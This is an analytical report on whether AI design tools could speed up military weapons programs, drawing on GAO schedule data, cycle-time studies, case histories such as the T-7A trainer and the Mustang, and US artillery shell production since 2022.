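One claim extends to hardware. The Chinese technology news site ITBear reported in June 2026 that a Beijing institute for AI in science had shortened the time between the idea for a rocket engine and its physical verification to two weeks. The article, *AI赋能科研新突破* (2026), also credits AI with a roughly thousandfold gain in computing efficiency. It gives no earlier time for comparison and doesn't explain what the physical verification involved.

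The table sorts these nine results by the furthest point each reached. It leaves out the Reuters review, which is about the use of AI models rather than designs for particular parts.

| Furthest point | Number of results | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Data ready for simulation | 1 | Pradas-Gómez and colleagues |
| Simulated or calculated design | 7 | Du and colleagues; Xu and colleagues; Starostina and colleagues; He and colleagues; Guo and colleagues; *LLM-Driven Framework for Industrial Design Automation*; ChatBearing, as described by UDLAP Observatorio Global |
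| Built prototype, not yet tested | 0 | None |
| Tested prototype | 1 claim, without published measurements | ITBear |
| Fielded item | 0 | None |

Universities and public research institutes have done most of this work. Weapons manufacturers seem to have published few measured results, perhaps because of secrecy or commercial interest, so they may know more than outsiders about how much AI helps their own design work. Most of the tests are also less than a year old, which partly explains the lack of fielded items. Even a very successful tool from early 2026 would have had little time to lead to a fielded weapon.

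The lack of tested prototypes is harder to excuse, at least for small parts, because a workshop could build a 20-centimeter wing and test it in a wind tunnel within weeks. Xu and colleagues did compare their system's airflow predictions with older wind-tunnel data for a standard wing section. The predictions were fairly accurate at small angles, but the errors grew as the wing approached a stall, where it starts to lose lift.

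## What the schedule records of major weapons programs show

GAO's July 2026 review covers 75 major defense acquisition programs, the US Department of Defense's costliest weapons programs. The 43 that had reached initial operational capability took an average of 132 months, or 11 years. Another 17 had yet to reach it and expected to take an average of 149 months, though both averages are probably too low.

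One reason is that they leave out the other 15 programs, which had no reported date or a classified one. Six programs in the review were still working out new dates, most after long delays. The expected dates may also slip. Over the past year, eight programs postponed steps such as operational testing or the full-rate production decision but kept the same IOC date, and GAO doubts that they can make up the time.

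Further delays to unfinished programs would probably change the average more than the missing dates would. The 60 programs with dates average 137 months. Adding six programs without dates, at 180 months each, would raise the average only to 141 months. If the 17 unfinished programs overran their current estimates by a fifth, it would rise to 145 months.

### Why other studies find shorter times

Tate found a median cycle time of about eight years across some 100 programs and subprograms, with no trend since the late 1980s. Dwyer studied more than 200 programs, going back to the early 1960s, and found a median of 6.6 years and a mean of 6.9. Among programs that had reached initial operational capability, later ones took no longer than earlier ones.

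The gap between Dwyer's seven years and GAO's 11 probably comes more from the choice of programs than from the difference between a median and a mean. Tate and Dwyer count later versions of a weapon separately, and many of those are quick upgrades. GAO also counts from an earlier date for programs that began on the middle tier of acquisition, a US route for rapid prototyping and fielding. A few very slow programs pulling up the mean can't explain most of the gap, because Dwyer's mean and median are almost the same.

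GAO also takes a snapshot of the programs that exist at one time, which overrepresents slow ones. Suppose the Pentagon starts one five-year program and one 15-year program every year. The average program takes ten years, but at any moment five short programs and 15 long ones are under way, and those 20 average 12.5 years. GAO's portfolio differs somewhat, because programs stay in it while the Pentagon is still buying the weapon, but the effect is probably similar.

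When Tate weighted his programs by what the Pentagon spent on buying the weapons, he saw a rise in cycle times among the most expensive ones. Procurement money may well go to slower programs than it used to, even though the typical program has not become slower. Tate suspects that a few expensive, prominent programs created the impression of a general slowdown.

Dwyer's flat trend could hide a recent slowdown because she sorted completed programs by the year they started. A program that started in 2012 could be included in 2020 only if it had taken eight years or less, so slower recent programs were left out. She found that unfinished programs had longer expected cycle times than completed ones, even after she excluded the newest, but this would be true in almost any year because slow programs stay unfinished longest. Tate avoided the problem with start years by sorting programs by the year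 they reached IOC, so his result is better evidence that the typical program hasn't slowed down since the 1980s.

Neither study provides much evidence about programs that the Pentagon canceled. Tate notes that between 1995 and 2009 only about a quarter of the Army's development money went to programs that delivered anything to the field. By 2016, the Marine Corps had been trying since 1995 to acquire a fast amphibious troop carrier, under three successive program names, and didn't expect one before 2025. Each new program is timed from its own start, so a 30-year wait can appear in the records as one program of ordinary length. If better design tools saved some programs from cancellation, troops would get weapons sooner, but average cycle times might not fall.

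Cycle times have also stayed fairly flat through decades of reform. Dwyer divided the period since the 1960s into eight reform eras and found that programs from the first three, which ended around 1980, were faster than programs from the next three. Programs that began while the Secretary of Defense's office kept tight central control reached IOC 15.6 months sooner, on average, than those that began under looser control. She can't show that the control caused this, since the eras differed in other ways. In a 2018 RAND study, *Benchmarking Schedules for Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, Light, Leonard and colleagues found that the era in which a program began helped predict when it would get its first production contract but not when it would reach IOC.

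### Did management rules slow down aircraft development?

Greenwalt's *Competing in Time* gives a much gloomier account. The article summarizes a 2021 report of the same name that he wrote with Dan Patt of the Hudson Institute. He blames the central planning that the Pentagon adopted between 1958 and 1961, above all a budgeting system that requires officials to predict their needs years ahead. By his count, starting a new program now takes seven years of decisions. Anything really new can then take another 21 years to reach initial operational capability, as the F-35 fighter did.

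The report includes a chart of aircraft development times, which Acquisition Talk's *Did the 5000-series lead to longer cycle time for aircraft development?* reproduces. The article also quotes Victoria Coleman, then the Air Force's chief scientist, on what seem to be the same figures. From 1945 to 1974, new aircraft took five years on average to reach initial operational capability. After 1975, when the Pentagon issued new acquisition rules, the time grew by about five years per decade. The F-18 took 11 years, the B-2 took 16 and the F-22 took 20.

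Acquisition Talk agrees that bureaucracy slowed programs down but disputes that 1975 was the turning point. The Pentagon had used the same review stages since 1962, and several of the fast aircraft programs of the 1970s, such as the A-10 and the F-16, had largely avoided the normal process. An early IOC date can also make an old program look faster than it was. The F-111 reached IOC in about six years, but the Air Force then needed several more to correct its defects.

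The choice of start date matters at least as much. Acquisition Talk's *How to rejuvenate speed in the aerospace and defense sector* (2022) makes this point about another chart of growing timelines. The F-18 took five years from its first flight, eight from the formal start of the program, or 11 from the prototype it was based on. The F-35 took 20 years from the start of its prototyping phase in 1995, but 13 from the start of full-scale development. Counting from the first flight for old aircraft and from the first prototype for new ones would show a slowdown even if there wasn't one.

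The aircraft that Coleman named are also among the most ambitious that the US has built. Dwyer's average for all military aircraft is 6.6 years. In her rough comparison with other developers, commercial aircraft went from about four years in 1965 to about seven, and China's J-20 fighter took about 15. The Pentagon's rules can't explain either case. But commercial vehicles went from about seven years to two over the same period, so modern products don't have to take longer.

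The evidence better supports Greenwalt's complaint about the years before a program formally starts. Smith and Friedmann (1980), in *An analysis of weapon system acquisition intervals, past and present*, studied aircraft, missiles and helicopters over 30 years. They found that the time from the start of full-scale development to the first operational delivery had hardly changed, but the planning phase before it had nearly doubled and production rates had fallen by half. Drezner and Smith (1990), in *An Analysis of Weapon System Acquisition Schedules*, concluded that design and development had apparently lengthened, though durations varied widely within each decade. Boyd and Mundt (1993), in *Schedule Estimating Relationships for the Engineering and Manufacturing Development*, found that programs, with planning included, lengthened by about ten months per decade, a sixth of the rate that Coleman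 gave for aircraft, and that the calendar year explained only a tenth of the variation.

A longer planning phase is ambiguous evidence about how much AI could speed up a program. Engineers spend some of that phase on design studies, which AI could shorten, and some of it waiting for officials to approve a requirement or a budget, a wait that faster design tools can't shorten.

### How much of the time goes to design

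Most studies of cycle time don't give the date a design was finished, which is needed to estimate design's share of a schedule. The closest substitute is the date of the critical design review, which follows the detailed design. Jardine, Moseley and colleagues (2019), in *Schedule Estimating Relationship (SER) Development Using Missile and Radar Datasets*, collected dates for 58 missiles and smart munitions and 53 radars. For radars, the average time from Milestone B, the usual formal start of a program, was 20 months to the critical design review and 80 months to initial operational capability (IOC). By this measure, design took about a quarter of the schedule.

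The radar figures come from samples of different sizes, because 27 programs had a date for the review and only 16 had one for IOC. The time to the review ranged from two to 46 months. One standard deviation below the average was nine months and one above was 31 months, equal to 11 and 39 percent of the average time to IOC.

Jardine and colleagues don't give an average time to the review for missiles, but they do give the dates for ATACMS, a US Army ballistic missile of the 1980s. Its design share was also about a quarter counting from Milestone B in February 1986, but the review came more than halfway through counting from Milestone A in October 1982.

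Light and colleagues date Milestone B for the KC-46, a US Air Force tanker based on the Boeing 767 airliner, to February 2011. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that officials had signed off on the critical design review in August 2013, and GAO dates the official initial operational capability (IOC) to October 2024.

For older aircraft, Boyd and Mundt list the dates of development contracts, first flights and initial operational capability (IOC). Eight of the new designs in their list, from the B-29 bomber to the S-3 antisubmarine aircraft, have all three dates in a plausible order.

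| Weapon | Interval | Months | Months from same start to IOC | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radars, average | Milestone B to critical design review | 20 | 80 | 25% |
| ATACMS missile | Milestone B to critical design review | 13 | 54 | 24% |
| ATACMS missile | Milestone A to critical design review | 53 | 94 | 56% |
| KC-46 tanker | Milestone B to critical design review | 30 | 164 | 18% |
| Eight older aircraft | Development contract to first flight | 15–45 | 49–99 | 24–66% |

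The shares for the older aircraft are higher partly because each aircraft had to be built before it could fly. The B-52A has the lowest share, the C-141 transport has the highest, and the middle of the group is about 45 percent.

The KC-46 shows why a low share of the schedule spent on design can mislead. Boeing finished the aircraft's critical design review a month early, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that problems with wiring bundles and the fuel management system then caused delays and helped push the company's own costs above $800 million. The original plan was to deliver the aircraft needed for IOC in August 2017, which would have put the review 38 percent of the way through the schedule. Delays lowered that figure to 18 percent, even though faults in the design caused some of them, so design can look less important to the schedule when its faults cause longer delays.

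Prototypes also make the dates harder to interpret. In a 1989 study by Bruce Harmon and colleagues, summarized by Boyd and Mundt, nine tactical aircraft typically first flew about 25 months after the development contract. Building a prototype beforehand shortened that interval by about three months but added 19 months before the contract.

From these figures, a reasonable estimate is that initial design takes about a quarter of the official cycle time, with a range of perhaps 10 to 40 percent. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold design uplift would then give a fielding uplift of 1.3, with a range of 1.1 to 1.6. Counting the design work before Milestone B, and the coding and redesign after the critical design review, might raise the share to half and the fielding uplift to 1.8. The datasets don't show which estimate is closer to the truth, because none of them separates redesign from the other work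 that follows the review.

Even a correct average would be a poor guide to some components. Jardine and colleagues warn that the aircraft or ship carrying a radar may determine the radar's schedule.

### What predicts a long schedule

Complexity is the most obvious explanation for why some programs take longer than others, but it is hard to measure. Tate counted the performance requirements each program had on file. Programs with more requirements took longer when defense budgets were growing, but not when budgets were shrinking. He suspects the count may partly reflect bureaucratic complexity. Jardine and colleagues tried hundreds of statistical models using technical features such as weight, range and speed. Their best model for missiles explained only 8 percent of the variation in schedules.

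Light and colleagues found that a program with twice the planned development budget took about 5 percent longer to reach initial operational capability (IOC), a small effect for such a large difference. After accounting for budget and other factors, they found no significant difference in time to IOC between new designs and modifications of old ones. If original design work set the pace, new designs should take longer, but they also tend to cost more to develop, so the budget figure may already include most of that effect.

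Programs also reached IOC sooner after Milestone B if they had spent more of their development money before it. In the RAND model, spending an additional ten percentage points of the development budget before Milestone B is associated with a cycle time about 6 percent shorter. Jimenez and White found a similar pattern. Part of the difference arises because cycle time excludes work done before Milestone B. But programs probably do save some time, because the early money pays for engineers to find out whether a new technology works before the rest of the program depends on it.

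Immature technology is fairly clearly linked to delay. Tate cites an Army review that advised planners to expect a new system built on proven technology to take six to 11 years from the first formal decision to Milestone C, when low-rate production begins. For a revolutionary weapon, it advised eight to 14 years, even if the program did everything right. AI could help engineers drop unpromising ideas sooner and prepare better experiments. But auditors generally call a technology mature only after a prototype has worked in realistic conditions, and showing that still takes hardware and time on a test range.

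Tate measured a program's optimism by comparing its planned cycle time with the average for similar weapons. A program planned for six years when the average is eight is 25 percent optimistic. He found that optimistic programs slipped more, and by a larger percentage than their optimism, which he thought might be a sign of deeper trouble. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because part of the result comes from measuring slippage against the shorter planned time. If the six-year program takes the usual eight years, it has slipped by 33 percent.

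Dwyer repeated the analysis on her larger set of programs and uses the result as her main evidence for a "speed limit". Her model predicts that a program with a plan 10 percent too optimistic will slip by about 26 percent. But it also predicts a slip of about 25 percent for a program with no optimism, and optimism explained only 3 percent of the variation. The speed limit may still exist, but this test is weak evidence for it. With a more realistic plan, a weapon would arrive closer to its promised date, but not necessarily any earlier. AI might help to forecast schedules, but it won't remove the services' incentive to promise an early date to get a program approved, and it could give them a new excuse to do so.

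OCX, the new ground control system for GPS satellites, had several of these problems at once. At Milestone B in November 2012, the Air Force planned to have the system's main version ready for operation in under four years, but by early 2016 the estimate had grown to almost nine. Light and colleagues describe an unrealistic schedule, poorly understood cybersecurity requirements, high staff turnover, software with many defects and 40 percent growth in the amount of code. GAO reports that the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended canceling the program in late 2025, after more than 13 years and $7 billion. Today's AI coding tools might have helped a lot with the defects and the extra code, but they would have done much less about the schedule and the turnover.

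The most hopeful evidence for AI design comes from a separate GAO analysis of design drawings. Programs that had released at least 90 percent of their drawings by the critical design review overran their schedules by 10.3 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for the others. At those rates, a program planned for eight years would take 8.8 years or 12. That difference of more than three years exceeds the 1.8 years the program would save by doing a two-year design ten times faster. GAO found similar gaps for programs that held an early design review or tested a complete prototype by the time of the critical design review.

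These are correlations, and simplicity may explain part of them, because a simple weapon made from proven parts is easier both to draw and to build. AI could help engineers finish 90 percent of the drawings sooner. But the drawings are useful because they show that engineers have settled how the parts fit together. If an AI tool produced them before that was settled, meeting the target would not prevent the delay.

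## Weapons that were designed quickly and what followed

Averages over dozens of programs can't isolate the effect of a quick design stage, because the programs differ in so many other ways. A few weapons were designed unusually quickly, and their later histories are rough natural experiments. AI probably played little part in any of these designs, so they show what tends to follow fast design in general.

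### A trainer that flew within three years

The T-7A Red Hawk is a US Air Force jet for training future fighter and bomber pilots. It goes through the same reviews and tests as a combat aircraft, though it is not a weapon. Boeing and the Swedish company Saab designed it using digital engineering, in which designers, suppliers and factory planners are supposed to work from one detailed computer model instead of separate drawings. A change to one part then appears everywhere in the model that it affects, and engineers can simulate assembly on a computer.

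The companies built two prototypes to compete for the contract. Boeing said the aircraft took 36 months to go from a firm concept to its first flight in December 2016. Boeing won the $9.2 billion contract in September 2018, and later credited digital methods with cutting assembly hours by 80 percent and software development time by half. In 2020 the Air Force announced that it would add an "e" before the names of digitally designed aircraft, starting with the eT-7A. The Air Force originally expected the aircraft to reach initial operational capability (IOC) in 2024.

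The production-representative T-7A took much longer to reach first flight. DOT&E's *T-7A Advanced Pilot Training (APT)* dates the Air Force's first test flight in one to 28 June 2023, 57 months after the contract. The nine tactical aircraft in Harmon's 1989 study typically needed about 25 months. The pandemic may explain some of the difference, but the prototypes also gave Boeing less of a head start than it seemed. Boeing flew them for 548.5 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *More Test T-7 Aircraft Could Help Air Force Make Up for Data*, but DOT&E will leave that data out of its final evaluation because the prototypes are "substantially different" from the aircraft the Air Force ordered. The flights still helped Boeing find problems.

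### What the T-7A's tests found

The worst problem was the escape system. The original version did not meet the Air Force's minimum safety requirements, and TWZ describes serious risks for smaller and lighter pilots and for ejections below 250 knots. The canopy has to break in the right pattern as the seat leaves the aircraft, but the redesigned canopy did not in a later test. In its latest assessment, DOT&E counted 17 of 22 test events complete. According to GAO, the program planned to finish qualifying the system only after the decision to start production.

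The aircraft also rocked from side to side when it flew with its nose high, though Boeing said in 2021 that it had fixed this fault. Tests in a climate chamber in February 2024 found several more problems, and the program needed a second round of tests in June 2025. According to Breaking Defense's *Inside the secret struggles of the Air Force’s T-7 Red Hawk* (2026), the T-7A still could not fly in rain in mid-2026 because water might get in around its access panels. Two people who know the program said the Air Force had taped up the aircraft during the climate tests.

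The ground simulators passed under 30 percent of key benchmarks, but the Air Force shipped them anyway because its training command wanted to start. Boeing also lacks data from suppliers on parts whose failure could kill somebody. As a result, the Air Force expects the first 82 aircraft, due by 2031, to fly with a "serious" airworthiness risk. Officials say the risk reflects missing data rather than known faults, and that some of the parts, such as the engine, have a long record in other aircraft. Data is also missing for repairs that squadrons can't do on the flightline. Breaking Defense's *‘High risk’ sustainment* (2026) quotes a source who thinks buying this data from suppliers will take years and hundreds of millions of dollars.

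The Air Force approved low-rate production on 23 April 2026, starting with 14 aircraft (Military Times, 2026). It plans to declare initial operational capability in fall 2027, nine years after the contract, and to start teaching new pilots in the aircraft in spring 2028. *Too easy to fly?* (Seck, 2026) also gives 2027 as the earliest date for entry into service. But GAO reports that operational testing of the initial capabilities will run until about April 2028, and the lowest-priority developmental tests until May 2029. The Air Force will therefore probably declare the aircraft operational before testing is complete.

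An earlier estimate had put initial operational capability (IOC) in 2028. The Air Force brought the date forward by no longer waiting for abilities that the T-38, the 60-year-old jet it wants to replace, also lacks. This is sensible if the T-38 is wearing out, but it means the Air Force recovered some of the time by lowering the standard.

People close to the program disagree about how much digital engineering helped. One told Breaking Defense that "the Air Force has no digital anything for the T-7". Rodney Stevens, the Air Force executive responsible for the program, said digital tools had sped up the design and allowed a faster way of assembling the aircraft. Both could be right, since Boeing may have used its model to design and assemble the aircraft faster while the Air Force's testers and maintainers never received enough of the model's data. The T-7A is therefore good evidence that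 a contractor's fast design doesn't guarantee early service, but weaker evidence about what digital engineering could do if everyone in a program used it.

### A fighter, a bomb and two uncrewed aircraft

The P-51 Mustang is probably the most famous quickly designed weapon. In early 1940 Britain wanted North American Aviation to build an existing fighter, the Curtiss P-40. North American offered to design a better fighter around the same type of engine. Britain ordered 320 in May 1940, before a prototype existed, and the prototype flew that October. It crashed in November after its engine lost its fuel supply, but production went ahead, and British squadrons had Mustangs by early 1942.

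These early Mustangs performed poorly at high altitude, so the British used them mainly for reconnaissance and ground attack. Engineers solved the problem by switching to another existing engine, the Rolls-Royce Merlin. A Mustang first flew with a Merlin in October 1942, and the US Army Air Forces began escorting bombers with the new version in December 1943. The P-51 first flew five months after it was ordered, but it took more than three and a half years from the order to enter service as a long-range escort.

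The GBU-28 bomb went from idea to combat in about six weeks. During the 1991 Gulf War, the US Air Force found that its bombs could not reach Iraq's deepest command bunkers. On 1 February, engineers began making bomb casings from surplus artillery barrels, which were very strong and already the right shape. They added an existing type of laser guidance kit. Later that month, one test bomb penetrated more than 100 feet into the desert, and another went through more than 20 feet of concrete on a test sled. F-111F aircraft dropped two GBU-28s on a bunker near Baghdad on the last night of the war. The Air Force later bought more, with purpose-made casings.

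The most recent cases are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters and that the Air Force calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs). The Air Force chose the two companies in April 2024, and their aircraft first flew 16 and 18 months later, in August and October 2025. Scanlon (2026) reports in *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* that both companies won production contracts in June 2026. The T-7A took more than seven and a half years to get from its main contract to a production contract.

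Testing continued after the production contracts. An F-22 directed a YFQ-44A in flight in a test that Singsit (2026), in *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*, reported in October, and a report in early December described a YFQ-42 launching an AIM-120 missile from its internal bay. In September the Air Force took delivery of an FQ-42 at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. (The "Y" in the earlier names marks a prototype.)

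*Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026) describes a plan that would require the Air Force to receive nearly 80 aircraft a year, on average, from mid-2026 to the end of 2032. In October, General Atomics brought in Spirit Defense, a Boeing subsidiary, to help raise output. Even if all goes well, the Air Force will have spent about two years going from contracts to production and about six more building up the fleet.

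| Weapon | Contract or start of work | First flight or test drop | Service | Useful numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-51 | May 1940 | October 1940 | Early 1942 | Escort missions from December 1943, more than 15,000 built in all |
| GBU-28 | February 1991 | February 1991 | February 1991 | Two dropped in the war |
| T-7A | September 2018 | December 2016 (prototype), June 2023 (representative aircraft) | IOC planned for fall 2027 | 351 planned over about a decade |
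| YFQ-42A | April 2024 | August 2025 | In testing and early production | At least 500 CCAs of all types planned by 2032 |
| YFQ-44A | April 2024 | October 2025 | In testing and early production | Included in the same 500 |

### Why some moved quickly after design

Reused parts helped all the fast programs. An engine that already powers another aircraft has a factory, a supply of spares and a record of its faults. The GBU-28's casing and guidance had similar advantages. The YFQ-44A uses a business-jet engine. Both uncrewed jets also grew out of earlier projects. General Atomics had flown a related aircraft, the XQ-67A, two months before the Air Force chose the company, and Anduril had bought a company that was already designing the Fury, the drone on which the YFQ-44A is based. Counting from April 2024 therefore understates how long both designs took.

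The GBU-28's narrow purpose also helped it reach the field quickly. It had to hit one kind of target from one kind of aircraft, with crews who already knew how to drop laser-guided bombs, so even two bombs were useful. The T-7A has to train students for decades and work with 46 ground simulators. It also carries people, so it needs an ejection seat, a breakable canopy and an oxygen system, which account for much of its most difficult testing. An uncrewed jet needs none of these, and its testers can take more risks because failures cost less.

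Wartime buyers sometimes accept weapons after very little testing, as they did with the GBU-28. A dud would have wasted a bomb and a dangerous flight, but leaving the bunker intact also had a downside. This reasoning doesn't apply well to a peacetime trainer. The Air Force has also cut testing of HACM, a hypersonic cruise missile, from seven planned flights to five. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* quotes GAO's warning that one serious failure would probably keep the program from finishing all five in time.

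Ordering equipment before testing has finished can save years, as Britain showed with the Mustang, but the equipment can also end up in storage. The US Army began developing IVAS, an augmented-reality headset for soldiers, in 2018. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) reports that the program made nearly 10,000 headsets of the first two versions, which did not meet soldiers' needs. They will go into storage, except for some that testers may use. After eight years, IVAS had a design and a working production line but still no fielded capability.

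### Does testing cause delay?

Program managers often cite problems found in testing to explain why their programs are late. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) calls testing the "canary in the coal mine" because it exposes schedules that were too optimistic from the start. Most of the T-7A's faults existed before testing revealed them. Its access panels would have leaked even if no one had tested them in a climate chamber, and a student would have been in more danger in an untested seat. Skipping such tests would have brought the official date forward without improving the aircraft.

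But testing also takes time, and GAO found that the Pentagon wastes some of it. Air Force testers said they had traditionally waited until a report was signed to share their findings, so engineers started repairs later than they could have. Negotiating with contractors for models and data sometimes took an extra year. In nearly half the programs GAO examined, officials drew up their acquisition strategies without asking testers for advice. The T-7A's strategy did not describe how testers would get timely access to Boeing's test data and digital model.

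GAO's July 2026 assessment gives three main causes for the latest delays to T-7A testing. The program needed more engineering analysis, its software took longer than expected, and too few aircraft were available because of maintenance staffing problems and a lack of spare parts. Workers sometimes had to take parts from one test aircraft to keep another flying. AI might well have helped with the analysis and software, especially since the backlog of analysis was partly due to a shortage of people, according to Boeing and Air Force documents. It would have helped less with the shortage of available aircraft.

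The number of months a program spent in testing is therefore a poor measure of the delay that testing causes. A better measure would separate the time spent fixing faults, the time spent waiting for data or aircraft, and the time the tests would take if everything worked. The public records of these programs don't separate them. The T-7A's record suggests that the first two are large, which gives some support to the view that better design will shorten the later stages by reducing rework.

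### What simulation can replace

A simulation includes only the effects that somebody has put into it. In a computer model, an access panel fits its frame perfectly unless an engineer adds the small gaps that appear in a factory. A simulation can also miss how a canopy cracks, how a tired student reacts, or what happens when two systems first share a power supply. Testers need physical results to check a simulation before they rely on it, so a radically new weapon needs more real tests than a modest variant of an old one.

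Simulation has replaced testing most fully where old test data is plentiful. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests before it stopped in 1992, and then came to rely on computer models, laboratory experiments and inspections to judge whether its warheads still worked. The models drew on data from those tests and were mostly used on designs that had already passed a full test.

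For conventional weapons, simulation has mostly added to physical tests or made them more productive. The US Army's test command has built digital versions of its vehicle ranges, where it can run far more trials than on the real ranges and simulate weather that doesn't occur on the test day. It has also held a test that combined real and virtual equipment across the country. Developers of LTAMDS, an Army air-defense radar, run simulations with data from real radars before they go to the range. If this helps them find faults earlier, it could shorten a program without removing any physical tests.

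Digital twins, the strongest version of digital engineering, might let simulation replace more physical testing because engineers can correct them as they learn how the real hardware behaves. The Pentagon has hardly tried them. Only four of the 48 programs that GAO reviewed in 2026 were developing or planning a full twin that met GAO's standard, and those four were still working out how best to build one. At least 30 of 41 programs had tested or planned to test a complete physical prototype in realistic conditions, but only five planned to connect it to a twin or a similar shared data system. The T-7A program has a digital model but no plans for a twin.

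The Army's Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, which will replace some Black Hawk helicopters, may offer a better test. The Army has made it a model program for digital engineering, received two virtual prototypes in July 2025, and plans a first flight in early 2028. Army leaders ordered production to start 18 months earlier than planned, although a risk analysis had warned that production could slip by as much as 18 months. Officials told GAO that the rush had made it harder to remove excess weight before the first physical prototype. If the aircraft arrives late, critics may blame the digital tools for a delay that the rushed schedule caused.

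### Fewer people to check the tests

A second natural experiment is under way at DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop work not required by law and cut its staff. The office lost nearly 100 civilian posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

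GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programs on its list. Remaining staff told GAO they had more programs to cover, some in fields they didn't know well, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. They also worried that the services could use the middle tier of acquisition to avoid some tests.

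The cuts to DOT&E probably won't save much time directly. The services run most of the tests, and shrinking the office doesn't give them more ranges, targets or aircraft. A smaller office could even slow programs down if they have to wait longer for somebody to approve a test plan. Some programs might reach IOC sooner because fewer people object, but units would then discover the remaining faults themselves. The cuts may also make it harder to tell what happened, since DOT&E's reports are among the main public sources on how well new weapons work.

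### What famous cases leave out

The P-51 succeeded, so people are more likely to remember it than the P-75, a fighter that General Motors began in October 1942. The P-75 also had a quick start and reused parts from other aircraft, including parts of their wings, tails and landing gear. It flew 13 months later, and by then the US Army had agreed to buy 2,500. Tests revealed poor handling and disappointing performance, and the Army canceled the order in 1944 after the company had built about a dozen. Someone who studied only the P-51 might wrongly conclude that reusing parts and ordering early reliably produce a successful aircraft.

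Failures can also be misleading. The T-7A drew close attention partly because Boeing and the Air Force had promised so much, and journalists obtained internal documents that outsiders rarely see for an ordinary program. Some of its faults might look normal if every trainer received the same scrutiny. The program also had a fixed-price contract, on which Boeing has lost billions of dollars, and a long dispute over data, either of which could have delayed a conventionally designed aircraft too.

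Case histories can still show what is possible and what filled the time after the design was ready. The GBU-28 shows that a military can field a new bomb within weeks under the right conditions, and the T-7A shows that a first flight reached in three years can be followed by more than a decade of other work. A handful of chosen cases can't show how much time faster design saves on average. To measure that, researchers would have to select programs by the speed of their design stage before knowing the outcomes, then follow all of them, including those that get little coverage. They could start now with the uncrewed fighters and the Army's new assault aircraft, which are still at an early enough stage.

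## Munitions and shipbuilding production as a limit on military power

Problems in design, testing or production can delay a new weapon, and case histories like the T-7A's rarely separate the three. The effect of production is easier to see in weapons that engineers finished designing years ago. If those are delivered slowly, faster design would not have helped.

### Artillery shells since 2022

The 155 mm shell, a forged steel body packed with explosive, is one of the simplest munitions an army uses. When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the US Army was already making its standard version, the M795, and output was about 14,000 shells a month. The Army set out to reach 100,000 a month because it was sending shells to Ukraine much faster than its plants could replace them.

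US Army output of 155mm shells doubled in 2023 to more than 28,000 a month, and Shephard Media's *US Army is close to producing 80,000 155mm shells per month* reported that the Army expected to reach 70,000 to 80,000 by the end of 2024. A February 2024 plan, described by UNITED24 Media, aimed for 75,000 by April 2025 and 100,000 by October. But by July 2025, production had been stuck at 40,000 for nearly a year, according to Minadeo's *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* (2025). Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025) reported that the Army's armaments chief still expected to miss the October goal by only a few months.

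The Defense Department's Inspector General then investigated and published *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026). (DoW stands for Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department.) Altman (2026) quotes the findings at length in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*. In March 2026, five months after the deadline, the Army was making 36,000 shells a month.

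| Date | Planned shells a month | Actual shells a month |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | No increase yet planned | About 14,000 |
| 2023 | Not stated | More than 28,000 |
| End of 2024 | 70,000–80,000 | About 40,000 |
| Mid-2025 | 75,000 (by April) | About 40,000 |
| March 2026 | 100,000 (by October 2025) | 36,000 |

The last figure is lower than the Army's figure for 2025. Some of these figures may describe production capacity and others actual output. Even the highest figure, 40,000, is only 40 percent of the goal.

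The inspectors calculated that donations, training and foreign sales had taken more than 3.6 million shells out of US stocks since the invasion. Even if the Army fired none in the meantime, replacing them would take more than eight years at 36,000 a month, or three years at 100,000 a month.

### Why a new shell plant made nothing

One set of plants forges the steel bodies of 155mm shells, and another fills them with explosive. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) gives inspectors' figures for the four plants that are supposed to be making the bodies.

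| Plant | Planned bodies a month | Bodies a month, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | About 10,000 |
| Total | 101,000 | About 46,000 |

The Mesquite plant, which cost the Army $469 million, opened in May 2024, and the Army advertised its high level of automation. By March 2026 it had not produced one shell body that met the specification. To save time, the contractor, General Dynamics, had bought machinery for an older shell, the M107, which dates to 1958 (Army Times, 2026), and tried to adapt it to the slightly longer and heavier M795. Officials knew the process was unproven but expected it to be faster than ordering new M795 equipment. General Dynamics is now replacing the machinery, reportedly with $200 million of its own money, and the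 Army has lowered the plant's planned output to 20,000 shell bodies a month.

The production line still had to be designed after the shell's design was finished. Better engineering tools might have shown, before the Army signed the contract, that the M107 machines would perform poorly, and that would have helped far more than a faster way to design shells. Studies of cycle time exclude production-line design because it happens after the weapon itself is complete. Scranton's shortfall comes from the more ordinary problem of upgrading the plant's equipment.

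The inspectors called shell bodies the limiting factor, and Task & Purpose reports that the filling plants work faster. However, monthly production of bodies exceeded that of finished shells by about 10,000, so bodies may not have been the only constraint. The Army was still expanding its filling capacity. The U.S. Army's *New production facility opens to streamline Army artillery production* reports that a new plant in Camden, Arkansas, will fill 50,000 shells a month once fully running, and its *US Army, industry partner open new artillery assembly facility* reports a figure of 12,000 for another in Parsons, Kansas. With these and a modernized plant in Iowa, the Army expects to have the capacity to fill 140,000 a month by December 2027, but it won't have that many bodies to fill unless the forging plants improve a lot.

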